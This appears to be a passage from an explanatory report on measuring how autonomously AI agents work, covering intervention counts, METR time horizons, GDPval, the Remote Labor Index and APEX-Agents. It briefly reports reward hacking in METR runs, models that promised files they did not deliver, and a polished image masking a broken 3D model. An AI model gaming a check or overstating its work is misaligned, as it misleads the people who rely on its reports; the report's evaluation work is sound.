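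Wang and colleagues recommend splitting work above the limit into simpler tasks that the agent can complete. If a person splits the work and puts the pieces together, the formula does not measure that help. An agent with a limit of five steps might need one hint on a six-step task, or it might need someone to redo the whole task.

### Approvals and interruptions in real use

Records of real use show how much help people give a system, which is not the same as how much it needs. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Fewer approvals would suggest that the agent needs less help, and more interruptions that it needs more, so the two figures can't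 both measure need. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to the system's ability. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7% because the user had received enough help to continue alone, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. Claude Code also stopped without being interrupted, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Some of those questions may have been unnecessary, but a plain count of stops would not distinguish them from the useful ones.

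For agents that customers built on its models, Anthropic estimated that people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Checking every action becomes impractical as the number of actions grows, and experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also bring them harder tasks. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that agents need less help with harder work.

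Intervention counts are more informative alongside success rates. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If people had just become careless, the success rate would probably not have risen. Together, the two changes are fairly good evidence that Claude Code became more capable, although Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded, and the staff may have learned to give it better instructions.

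A test should report success rates alongside the amount of human input, because a system that uses little help may be failing. In the equal-partnership runs in *HAS-Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4 used less human input on research than any other model did in any field, but it handed in proposals without consulting its partner and completed none of the tasks to the required standard. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, had a success rate of only 1.7% in coding, even though its partner accounted for 41% of the steps.

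Some counts of human involvement measure how much a system is allowed to do alone rather than how much help it needs. For agents that do chemistry, *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) suggests reporting a mandatory human-intervention rate, which is the number of compulsory human checks divided by the number of consequential decisions. If a quoting system makes eight such decisions and the company requires approval for two, the rate is 0.25. The company could halve that rate by dropping one approval, without changing the system.

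*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal, to detect approvals that have become a formality. If a reviewer never edits anything, the agent may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped reading. The paper therefore also suggests inserting proposals with serious errors to see whether reviewers notice, and blocking the resulting actions so that they do no harm.

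Conversation records have the same limitation. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts conversations by how much control the human keeps, from none to continuous involvement. One category is for tasks where the AI "needs minimal human input for optimal performance". But a transcript shows only what a person contributed, not how well the AI would have done without it.

### How the helper affects the result

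A controlled test can show how a system performs without help, but when people help, the result also depends on them. In *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, people could take over from the agent whenever they chose. On tasks at the second difficulty level, their help raised the success rate of the model Qwen2.5-VL from 6.7% to 66.7% and cut the average number of steps from 44.6 to 12.5. At least some of the improvement came from people doing the work themselves, so the test also records how many seconds they spent operating the software.

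When the agents in that test had to ask for help, they gained little because they rarely asked. This is a problem for assisted evaluation, where the user helps only on request. An agent that does not realise it is stuck may fail repeatedly, even if one comment would have been enough.

Skilled helpers can also hide how little an agent contributes. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), 20 experts who could use agents did better than agents working alone at every level of difficulty, and the experts' scores hardly fell on the harder office tasks. The comparison cannot show how much the agents added, since the experts might have done as well without them.

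One remedy is to let helpers comment on the work but not change it. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 322 simple jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Expert freelancers marked each attempt against a list of criteria, and the agents revised failed work using the freelancers' comments. After one revision, the share of jobs completed rose from 39.8% to 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 19.9% to 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 19.6% to 33.5% for GPT-5. However, the comments covered the same criteria that decided the final mark, and few clients give such precise feedback. Some of the jobs might also have passed on a second attempt without comments.

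Yi and colleagues also calculate when such help is worth buying. If feedback adds *c* to the cost of a job and *s* to the chance of success, it pays only when a successful job is worth more than *c*/*s*. For Claude Sonnet 4, *s* was about 0.115, so expert comments costing a hypothetical $20 would pay only if a successful job were worth more than about $174.

Two helpers with the same instructions and information can still produce different scores. When Wu and colleagues changed only how the simulated partner worked with GPT-4.1, the success rate varied by 33 percentage points in research and 22 in coding, but by less than seven in customer service. The partner's share of the steps varied by at most four percentage points, so counting interventions alone would not have revealed the cause.

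Simulated helpers are cheap and can repeat the same test many times, but they don't fully substitute for people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as a customer-service agent and changed the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then recruited people to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with a simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate had been 60%. The success rate also differed between groups of people, at 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

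When a test is meant to measure help, it matters how simulated users differ from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. If a simulated client volunteers the delivery address, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent would have asked for it. Existing checks on simulators can also miss faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tried three such checks on a simulated user that gave one agent more favourable feedback. None detected the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and rankings.

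Evaluators can reduce these problems by deciding in advance what a helper may say, using several helpers, and recording their time. They can also have the helpers do some of the tasks alone. If a manager needs 40 minutes to prepare a quote unaided and 35 to guide the agent to an acceptable one, the agent has saved five minutes, even if evaluators rate it Level 3 based on the log.

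## How long a task can a system complete alone, and how reliably?

Wang and colleagues count the steps in a task to find the limit of what an agent can do alone. METR instead measures how long a skilled person takes to complete the task. Most readers can picture a job that takes a professional two hours, though few know how hard a given benchmark is. A system's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the system will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

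Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. When METR announced the paper (2025), it explained the interest in task length by noting that agents often seemed to have the skill and knowledge for each step but struggled to string many steps together. The time human experts took on a task also strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

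### From timed tasks to a curve

METR first chooses tasks with results that a program can check. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 of these tasks (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. A system might have to write a single function or train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Each task has written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a scoring program that returns success or failure.

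METR then pays professionals to do the same tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people typically attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts only, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* completion times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours and a fourth gives up, the task counts as a two-hour task. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes, because one slow attempt affects it more.

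Before the main test, METR tries the model on a small, separate set of tasks, chooses a scaffold that suits it, and fixes faults unrelated to its ability. The agent then attempts each task in the suite six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score without doing what the task intended, and the reviewers rescore those runs if necessary.

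The last step is to fit a curve of success against human time. Let *t* be the human time for a task, *h* the agent's 50% horizon, and *β* a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is

success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best fit the agent's record of successes and failures. If *β* is 0.86, each doubling of a task's length divides the ratio of successes to failures by 2^0.86, or about 1.8. An agent with a 10-hour horizon would then succeed on about 64% of five-hour tasks, 50% of 10-hour tasks and 36% of 20-hour tasks.

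The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Setting success equal to *p* and rearranging gives (*t*/*h*)^*β* = 1/*p* − 1, so the horizon at reliability *p* is

*h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

### What higher reliability costs

For an imaginary system with *h* = 10 hours and *β* = 0.86, the formula gives these horizons:

| Success rate required | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
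| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 95% | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

Whether this system counts as autonomous or limited therefore depends on how reliable its user needs it to be. It is autonomous on two-hour tasks if the user can accept one failure in five. For a user who can accept only one failure in a hundred, it is limited on any task longer than three minutes, because a person would have to check its work. If the same curve held for price quotes, and a quote takes an account manager 40 minutes, the system would get about 91% of the quotes right, which is below the 95% that the firm might accept for small orders.

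Real systems show a similar drop. METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The 5.5-fold ratio between the two horizons implies a *β* of about 0.81, close to the value in the example. The same thread gives o3, an earlier OpenAI model, a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. GPT-5 improved on o3 by about half at the 50% level but only a quarter at the 80% level.

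The 99% figure in the table is an extrapolation. The curve is fitted mostly to tasks that a system fails often or sometimes, and the calculation assumes that the curve keeps the same shape where failures are very rare. The 99% figure is also sensitive to the slope, *β*. With the 50% horizon still at 10 hours, a *β* of 0.6 would give an 80% horizon of one hour and a 99% horizon of 17 seconds. A *β* of 1.2 would give an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 99% horizon of about 13 minutes. Doubling *β* therefore increases the 80% horizon by a factor of about three and the 99% horizon by a factor of about 46.

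METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It says an accurate one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and harder to get reliable human times for. Broken tasks would also have a greater effect. If the scoring program is faulty on two tasks in a hundred, even a perfect system cannot score above 98%. A system would also have to complete about 300 separate tasks of similar length without a failure before an evaluator could be 95% confident that its true success rate was at least 99%. Time Horizon 1.1 has fewer tasks than that across all lengths.

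METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow much like the published ones, because the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar. This is reasonable, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it looks. METR explains in its note on the limitations of time horizons that the 80% figure is not fully independent of the 50% figure, since a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. Suppose a new model does better than its predecessor on very long tasks and equally well on short ones. The best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and a flatter curve can predict *less* success on short tasks. The new model's 80% horizon may then be shorter than its predecessor's, even though it performs no worse at any task length.

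### Two common misreadings

METR leaves the agent's own time out of the calculation, so a 10-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works for 10 hours. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. They take fewer actions, often writing a program in a single step where a person would revise it, and they need to look up less.

A system with a 50% horizon of 10 hours may reliably complete some 10-hour tasks and reliably fail others. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the 60% or so expected if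 each outcome depended only on the system and the task's length.

The benefit of retrying depends on how a system's failures are spread across tasks. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task near its horizon, three attempts would produce at least one success on 87.5% of tasks. If it instead always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third and had an even chance on the rest, three attempts would produce at least one success on only about 63%. A horizon also does not help a user identify the tasks that the system always completes, because it describes tasks only by their length.

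### From minutes to a working week

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a 50% horizon of about four minutes, roughly the time it takes a person to look up a fact online. In METR's first dataset, published in March 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line, and better than a hyperbolic curve, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

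By the end of 2025 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and METR was running short of tasks that the best models could not do. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs tasks on both sides of it. If the system succeeds at nearly everything, that length lies beyond the available tasks, and many different curves fit the results about equally well. The long tasks added in Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026) made the estimates more precise but did not remove the problem. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

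A month later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, advised against taking the 12 hours literally. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the central estimates alone would imply a doubling time of about two months. But the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the upper end is about thirteen times that estimate, so the results are compatible with almost no progress or with a thirteenfold jump.

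In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. The next month, METR (2026) tested the newer Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model completed some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It still sometimes misinterpreted nuanced instructions, so the failure to find a limit did not show that it was reliable.

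METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). It also adds open-ended tasks that call for judgement, on which the models did less well.

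The best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of them, citing the technology publication The Information, and puts the doubling time for task length at roughly 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, or roughly a working week.

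A time horizon of "a working week" means little without a success rate. If a week is the system's 50% horizon and the slope is the same as in the earlier example, the system would complete half of week-long tasks, 80% of tasks that take about eight hours, and 99% of tasks that take about 11 minutes.

The doubling time indicates how long closing such gaps might take. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original doubling time of seven months. If the slope stays the same, new systems' 80% horizon would match today's 50% horizon in about eight months, and their 99% horizon would match it in about 28 months. These figures assume that the trend continues and that the curve keeps its shape at high reliability, which nobody has measured.

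Some accounts of the update understate the change in pace. Newsroom America and Faisal both attribute a doubling time of about four months to METR's original chart, but the original figure was seven months, and the shorter one comes from later data. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reports that METR's method gives about four months on Time Horizon 1.1. A change in the tasks could explain the small difference between four months and 3.6, so that difference is not good evidence of a further acceleration.

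### Are the human times right?

Every time horizon depends on estimates of how long the tasks take humans. If those estimates are too high, the tasks look harder than they are and the horizons come out too long.

METR bases its task times on paid workers who have never seen the project before. It says these times probably overstate how long an expert would take, because a professional doing equivalent work in a regular job has much more context. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Suppose a contractor needs 10 hours to fix a fault in an unfamiliar program and the engineer who maintains it needs three. An agent that fixes the fault has completed a 10-hour task by METR's measure but has saved the engineer at most three hours.

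The treatment of failures has the opposite effect. METR counts only the time of people who complete a task. Most people may fail a hard task, and those who succeed may also be the fastest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, finds that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by between 28% and 47%.

Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, METR used an expert's estimate of the human completion time because it could not obtain measured times or judged them invalid, for instance when too few people succeeded. These gaps are concentrated among the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. According to Faisal, the human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates.

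Cost helps explain this. Four attempts at a week-long task take about 160 hours of professional work, and a suite needs dozens of such tasks. Some attempts will fail and give no completion time. An expert's estimate is much cheaper, but the expert may have to judge the length of a job that nobody has completed under the test's conditions.

METR treats the human time for each task as exact. When ErnestScribbler's reanalysis allowed for error in those times, the confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. The change is modest because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out. Errors in the same direction on every task would not cancel out, and if they were as large as the typical difference between two people's times, they would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of 10 hours could then be anything from about 4 hours 20 minutes to 23 hours.

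*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way to avoid timing people afresh for every benchmark. It estimates each task's difficulty from the results of many AI models, then converts difficulty into human time using tasks for which human times are known. This would make comparing benchmarks much cheaper. The method relies on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. It works only where that is true, and the times it predicts cannot serve as independent evidence for it.

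### Are longer tasks harder for AI?

METR's curve assumes that multiplying the time a task takes a human by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Going from three minutes to 30 should then add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's results for the 228 tasks.

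They used item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. Here, the AI systems are the students and the tasks are the questions. They allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to be curved. They also accounted for related tasks tending to have similar results, and for repeated attempts at one task providing less information than attempts at different tasks.

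Over most of the range, the longer the suite's tasks took humans, the harder they were for AI systems, but average difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes. A system whose horizon rose from four minutes to 15 had therefore improved much less than it appears to have on METR's chart, because its chance of success had risen only slightly on tasks of every length.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the more flexible curve was just fitting noise by dividing the task families into five groups, fitting the curve to four and predicting the results in the fifth. Their estimates were more accurate than METR-style estimates on all 12 of their measures. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to rule out chance, so the evidence comes mainly from the overall results. The flat region is also a problem for *BRIDGE* and any other method that uses a task's difficulty for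 AI systems to infer how long it takes humans. If two-minute and 30-minute tasks are equally hard for AI systems, such a method cannot tell them apart from the systems' results.

The correction matters most for models from the GPT-4 period. For six systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, the new estimates differ substantially from the old ones, and some fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The old and new curves are almost the same for the strongest systems, so the correction changes estimates of past AI progress more than estimates of what recent models can do.

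Nguyen and Fithian's data stop at about 30 hours, and they point out that there is no prior reason for the roughly straight relationship to continue beyond that. A task that takes a person two weeks might be much harder for an AI system than one that takes a week, because early mistakes have longer to cause damage. Or it might be barely harder, if the second week is more of the same kind of work. In the first case, progress on METR's chart would appear to slow down even if models kept improving at the same rate, and in the second it would appear to speed up.

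In a note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry explains that the results depend more on choices in the analysis as models complete more of the suite. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which limits how far the data can move the fitted values. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Barry also tried giving every system the same value of *β*, and Nguyen and Fithian confirm that this usually predicts the results better than a separate value for each. With a shared *β*, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every system, so GPT-5's gain over o3 would no longer be smaller at 80% than at 50%. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

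### Why the trend is firmer than the horizons

The growth rate of the horizons is much more robust than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler's doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, including those that changed the horizons by a factor of two. This is because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon, which leaves the doubling time unchanged. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the growth. They note that the method calculates horizons without using the models' release dates, so it does not build in the trend.

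They also calculated an ability score for each system, which does not have to be expressed in human time. When rescaled to the same range, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to track rising ability on these tasks well, even where its minutes are wrong. The claim that growth is exponential is less well supported, because it depends on the conversion into human time. The ability scores have no natural unit, and progress that looks exponential in hours looks like a steady rise on the ability scale.

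An error that grows with the length of the task would affect the trend. Suppose experts estimate one-hour tasks correctly but think 20-hour tasks take 40 hours. An apparent rise in the horizon from one hour to 40 would then be a rise from one to 20, or 4.3 doublings instead of 5.3, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would actually be about 4.4 months. But if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data. METR says the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the suite.

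Forecasts of future time horizons are uncertain even when past results are measured well. Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to the Time Horizon 1.1 results and found that they matched the existing data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Extrapolating to other kinds of work is riskier still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from METR's chart with those that OpenAI and Google report for real work at the companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap does not directly measure error in the chart, because the projections also rely on a separate index of model ability. Much of the gap may come from the difference between tidy test tasks and everyday work.

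## How is open-ended professional work compared with a professional's?

METR chose most of its tasks so that a program could check the results, but most professional work has no answer key. Suppose a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field investigators' reports on an insurance claim into one. A program could check the dates and the claimant's name, but not whether the report gives the evidence the right weight or whether an insurer could act on it. Two experienced supervisors would write different reports, and both might be good.

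Three benchmarks evaluate open-ended work in different ways. In GDPval, experts decide whether the AI's work is better than a professional's. In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work. APEX-Agents uses questions whose answers must contain particular facts, however the rest is written.

### GDPval: choosing the better deliverable

Patwardhan and colleagues chose GDPval's 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they picked the occupations that have the highest total wages and consist mainly of computer work. Professionals in those occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task went through about five human reviews. The median task takes a professional four hours, and the longest take weeks.

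The insurance report is one of the GDPval tasks that Brand and Burnham summarise. The model receives the brief, the two field reports and some images, and must return a PDF. OpenAI runs the model three times, and three graders from the occupation compare each PDF with the report a human professional wrote. Each grader sees the brief, the files and the unlabelled reports, then ranks the reports or declares a tie, and explains the choice. A comparison takes over an hour on average.

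The task therefore produces nine verdicts. If the model won three, tied two and lost four, its win-or-tie rate on the task would be five-ninths, or 56%. OpenAI's published figures cover the 220 tasks it has made public.

The graders could sometimes guess which report came from a model. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change their style. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

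In the original 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. The most common reason that Claude, Grok and Google's Gemini lost was that they had not fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't supply it. GPT-5 followed instructions better and lost mainly because of formatting. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, at 74%.

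### Why a win-or-tie rate is not a completion rate

GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74% means that the grader did not prefer the professional's work in 74% of comparisons. This is different from the percentage of tasks the model completed, because a deliverable can be usable even when the grader prefers the professional's.

In Patwardhan and colleagues' second review of GPT-5's losing work, experts rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic and judged about 23% better than the professional's after all. Nearly half was acceptable but weaker. GPT-5 won about 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%, and the bad or catastrophic losses made up at most about 18% of all its work. If everything that won or tied was usable, then at least four-fifths of GPT-5's work was usable, about twice its win rate.

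A deliverable can win or tie without being good enough. Suppose the human supervisor's report and the model's report both leave out an important witness. A grader might call them equal even though the insurer might send both back.

Ties also change which win-or-tie rate represents parity. If graders declare a tie in 20% of comparisons between two equally good professionals, each wins 40% and has a win-or-tie rate of 60%. Parity is therefore 50% plus half the share of ties. Counting ties with wins can hide differences between models, too. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. Their win-or-tie rates differ by three percentage points, but their win rates differ by ten. Epoch AI, the research institute where Burnham works, gives both measures on its GDPval page.

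The latest GDPval scores come from Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help train and test AI models. In late November 2026, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 88.3% on 213 of the public tasks. The page does not explain how Mercor graded the work, so readers can't assume this score is comparable with the earlier win-or-tie rates, the last of which was 74%.

Opus 5.5 scored only 75.8% on Mercor's extended version of the test, for which the company's experts wrote 132 new tasks. The new tasks may be harder, or models may have seen some of the public ones in training. Models may also benefit a little from hindsight, because they can now look up what happened in periods that some tasks treat as current or future. Brand and Burnham found that this applies to about 5% of GDPval tasks, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. Even if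 hindsight turned all of those tasks from failures into successes, it would explain less than half of the gap.

### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers have already finished. The researchers, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought most of the projects on Upwork. They discarded those that were incomplete, required conversation with the client or could not be displayed in a web browser, and kept 240. Each project has a brief, any input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means were higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

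In one project, a client wants to see an existing engagement ring with its emerald-cut centre stone replaced by a marquise cut, which is a pointed oval. The agent receives a photograph of the ring and a table of specifications. It must deliver a 3D model and photorealistic images of the new ring in rose gold and yellow gold. An evaluator studies the brief and the freelancer's ring, opens the agent's files and chooses one of three ratings:

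| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The work satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's, or is much worse, so that a reasonable client would not accept it |
| 2 | The work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it |
| 3 | As for 2, and the work is better overall than the freelancer's |

Three evaluators rate each deliverable and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3.

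The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a 2026 update, shows what several models did with this brief. The ring by Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was far better than earlier attempts, but its prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were rounded and looked careless and unprofessional. A client would not have accepted the ring, so it added nothing to Fable 5's automation rate, the same result as submitting no work at all.

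Evaluators judge each deliverable as a whole because Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics first and found them insufficient. A design could meet every criterion and still look amateurish. Evaluators are told to accept the same minor flaws and omissions from the agent that the client tolerated from the freelancer. They can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable, and the average evaluation took 11.4 minutes.

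Agents do succeed on some projects. One client wanted two Halloween advertisements for Facebook that combined photographs of food with the details of a sale. Manus, a commercial agent, made two that evaluators accepted. Other early successes included creating sound effects for a video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and making interactive charts.

### From six projects to 38

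When the benchmark launched in October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, shows how the best scores have risen since. The last column converts the rates into numbers of projects.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
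| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

In July, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported Fable 5's result as 16.1%, but the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs now both give 15.8%. No scores appear to have been published for models released since, such as Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so the best rate today may well be higher. Scale Labs gives no margin of error. If the 240 projects are treated as a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's true rate could be from about 12% to 21%. The equivalent range for Manus is about 1% to 5%, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

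A $50 logo and a $5,000 animation count equally toward the automation rate. At launch, Manus had completed projects worth $1,720 out of a total of nearly $144,000, so it had automated 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their value.

The 15.8% rate is also not the share of all freelance work that Fable 5 could do. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, which makes the rate lower than it would be for the whole market. They also left out tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with people, which probably makes it higher.

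### How and why the deliverables fail

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' comments on about 400 deliverables from the launch agents. About 46% of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent between files. Some had several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others drew a house that changed shape between views, or floor plans that did not match the client's sketches.

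Many of these mistakes would be obvious to anyone who looked at the finished work. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the agents' inability to check their work, especially when that meant walking through a 3D building or playing a game. For example, an agent can write the code for a floor plan without seeing that a wall is in the wrong place.

Some faults in the 2026 deliverables are harder to spot. One project includes redesigning a bathroom and supplying a 3D model and realistic images of it. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive image made with a picture generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the image might have accepted it and found out later that the model didn't match.

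The Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that the agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time increased. Models could not do some jobs that are quick for a specialist, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The Center therefore concluded that a time horizon does not suit this benchmark. In GDPval, by contrast, win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

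### Preference and acceptance

GDPval measures whether graders prefer a model's work to a professional's, so its standard depends on how good that professional's work is. A model's sound but plain insurance report will lose to a superb one. Testing whether the work is acceptable comes closer to what people usually mean by autonomous work, because it measures whether someone can use the result.

The Remote Labor Index gives a 2 only to work that is acceptable and satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did. Work that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but still acceptable has no obvious place on the scale. This hardly mattered when most deliverables had glaring faults, but it will matter more as the work improves. GPT-5's results on GDPval suggest that a large share of work can fall into this group.

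A perfect score on either benchmark would be above the ordinary human level. The Remote Labor Index included only freelancers' work that had successfully completed the project, and a second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes disappoint the client.

Preference judgments are better than the automation rate for tracking progress among systems that mostly fail. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators judge which of two AI deliverables was closer to being acceptable. They converted these judgments into scores using Elo, a rating system from chess, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411, while only four projects separated them on the automation rate.

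### APEX-Agents: finding the right facts

In the tests described so far, the agent receives the files it needs and little else. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) instead hides the necessary files among many others. Mercor, which made the benchmark, had teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spend five to ten days on an imaginary project, with one member playing the customer. Everything a team produced, including emails, research, spreadsheets and slides, became a "world" for the agent to work in. There are 33 worlds, with an average of 166 files each, and the original benchmark had 480 tasks divided equally among the three professions.

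One banking task is to calculate the price-to-earnings ratio of Kenvue (KVUE), a consumer-health company, to two decimal places. The brief specifies the share price implied by a discounted cash flow model, which values a company by the cash it should generate in future. It also specifies diluted earnings per share from a particular set of accounts. Diluted earnings per share include shares the company may still have to issue, for instance to employees with stock options.

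The agent has to find the right model and the right accounts, take one number from each and divide. If the model implies a price of $24.00 and diluted earnings are $0.75 a share, the answer is 32.00. An agent that used a market price of $18.00 instead would answer 24.00, which is wrong even though the division is correct.

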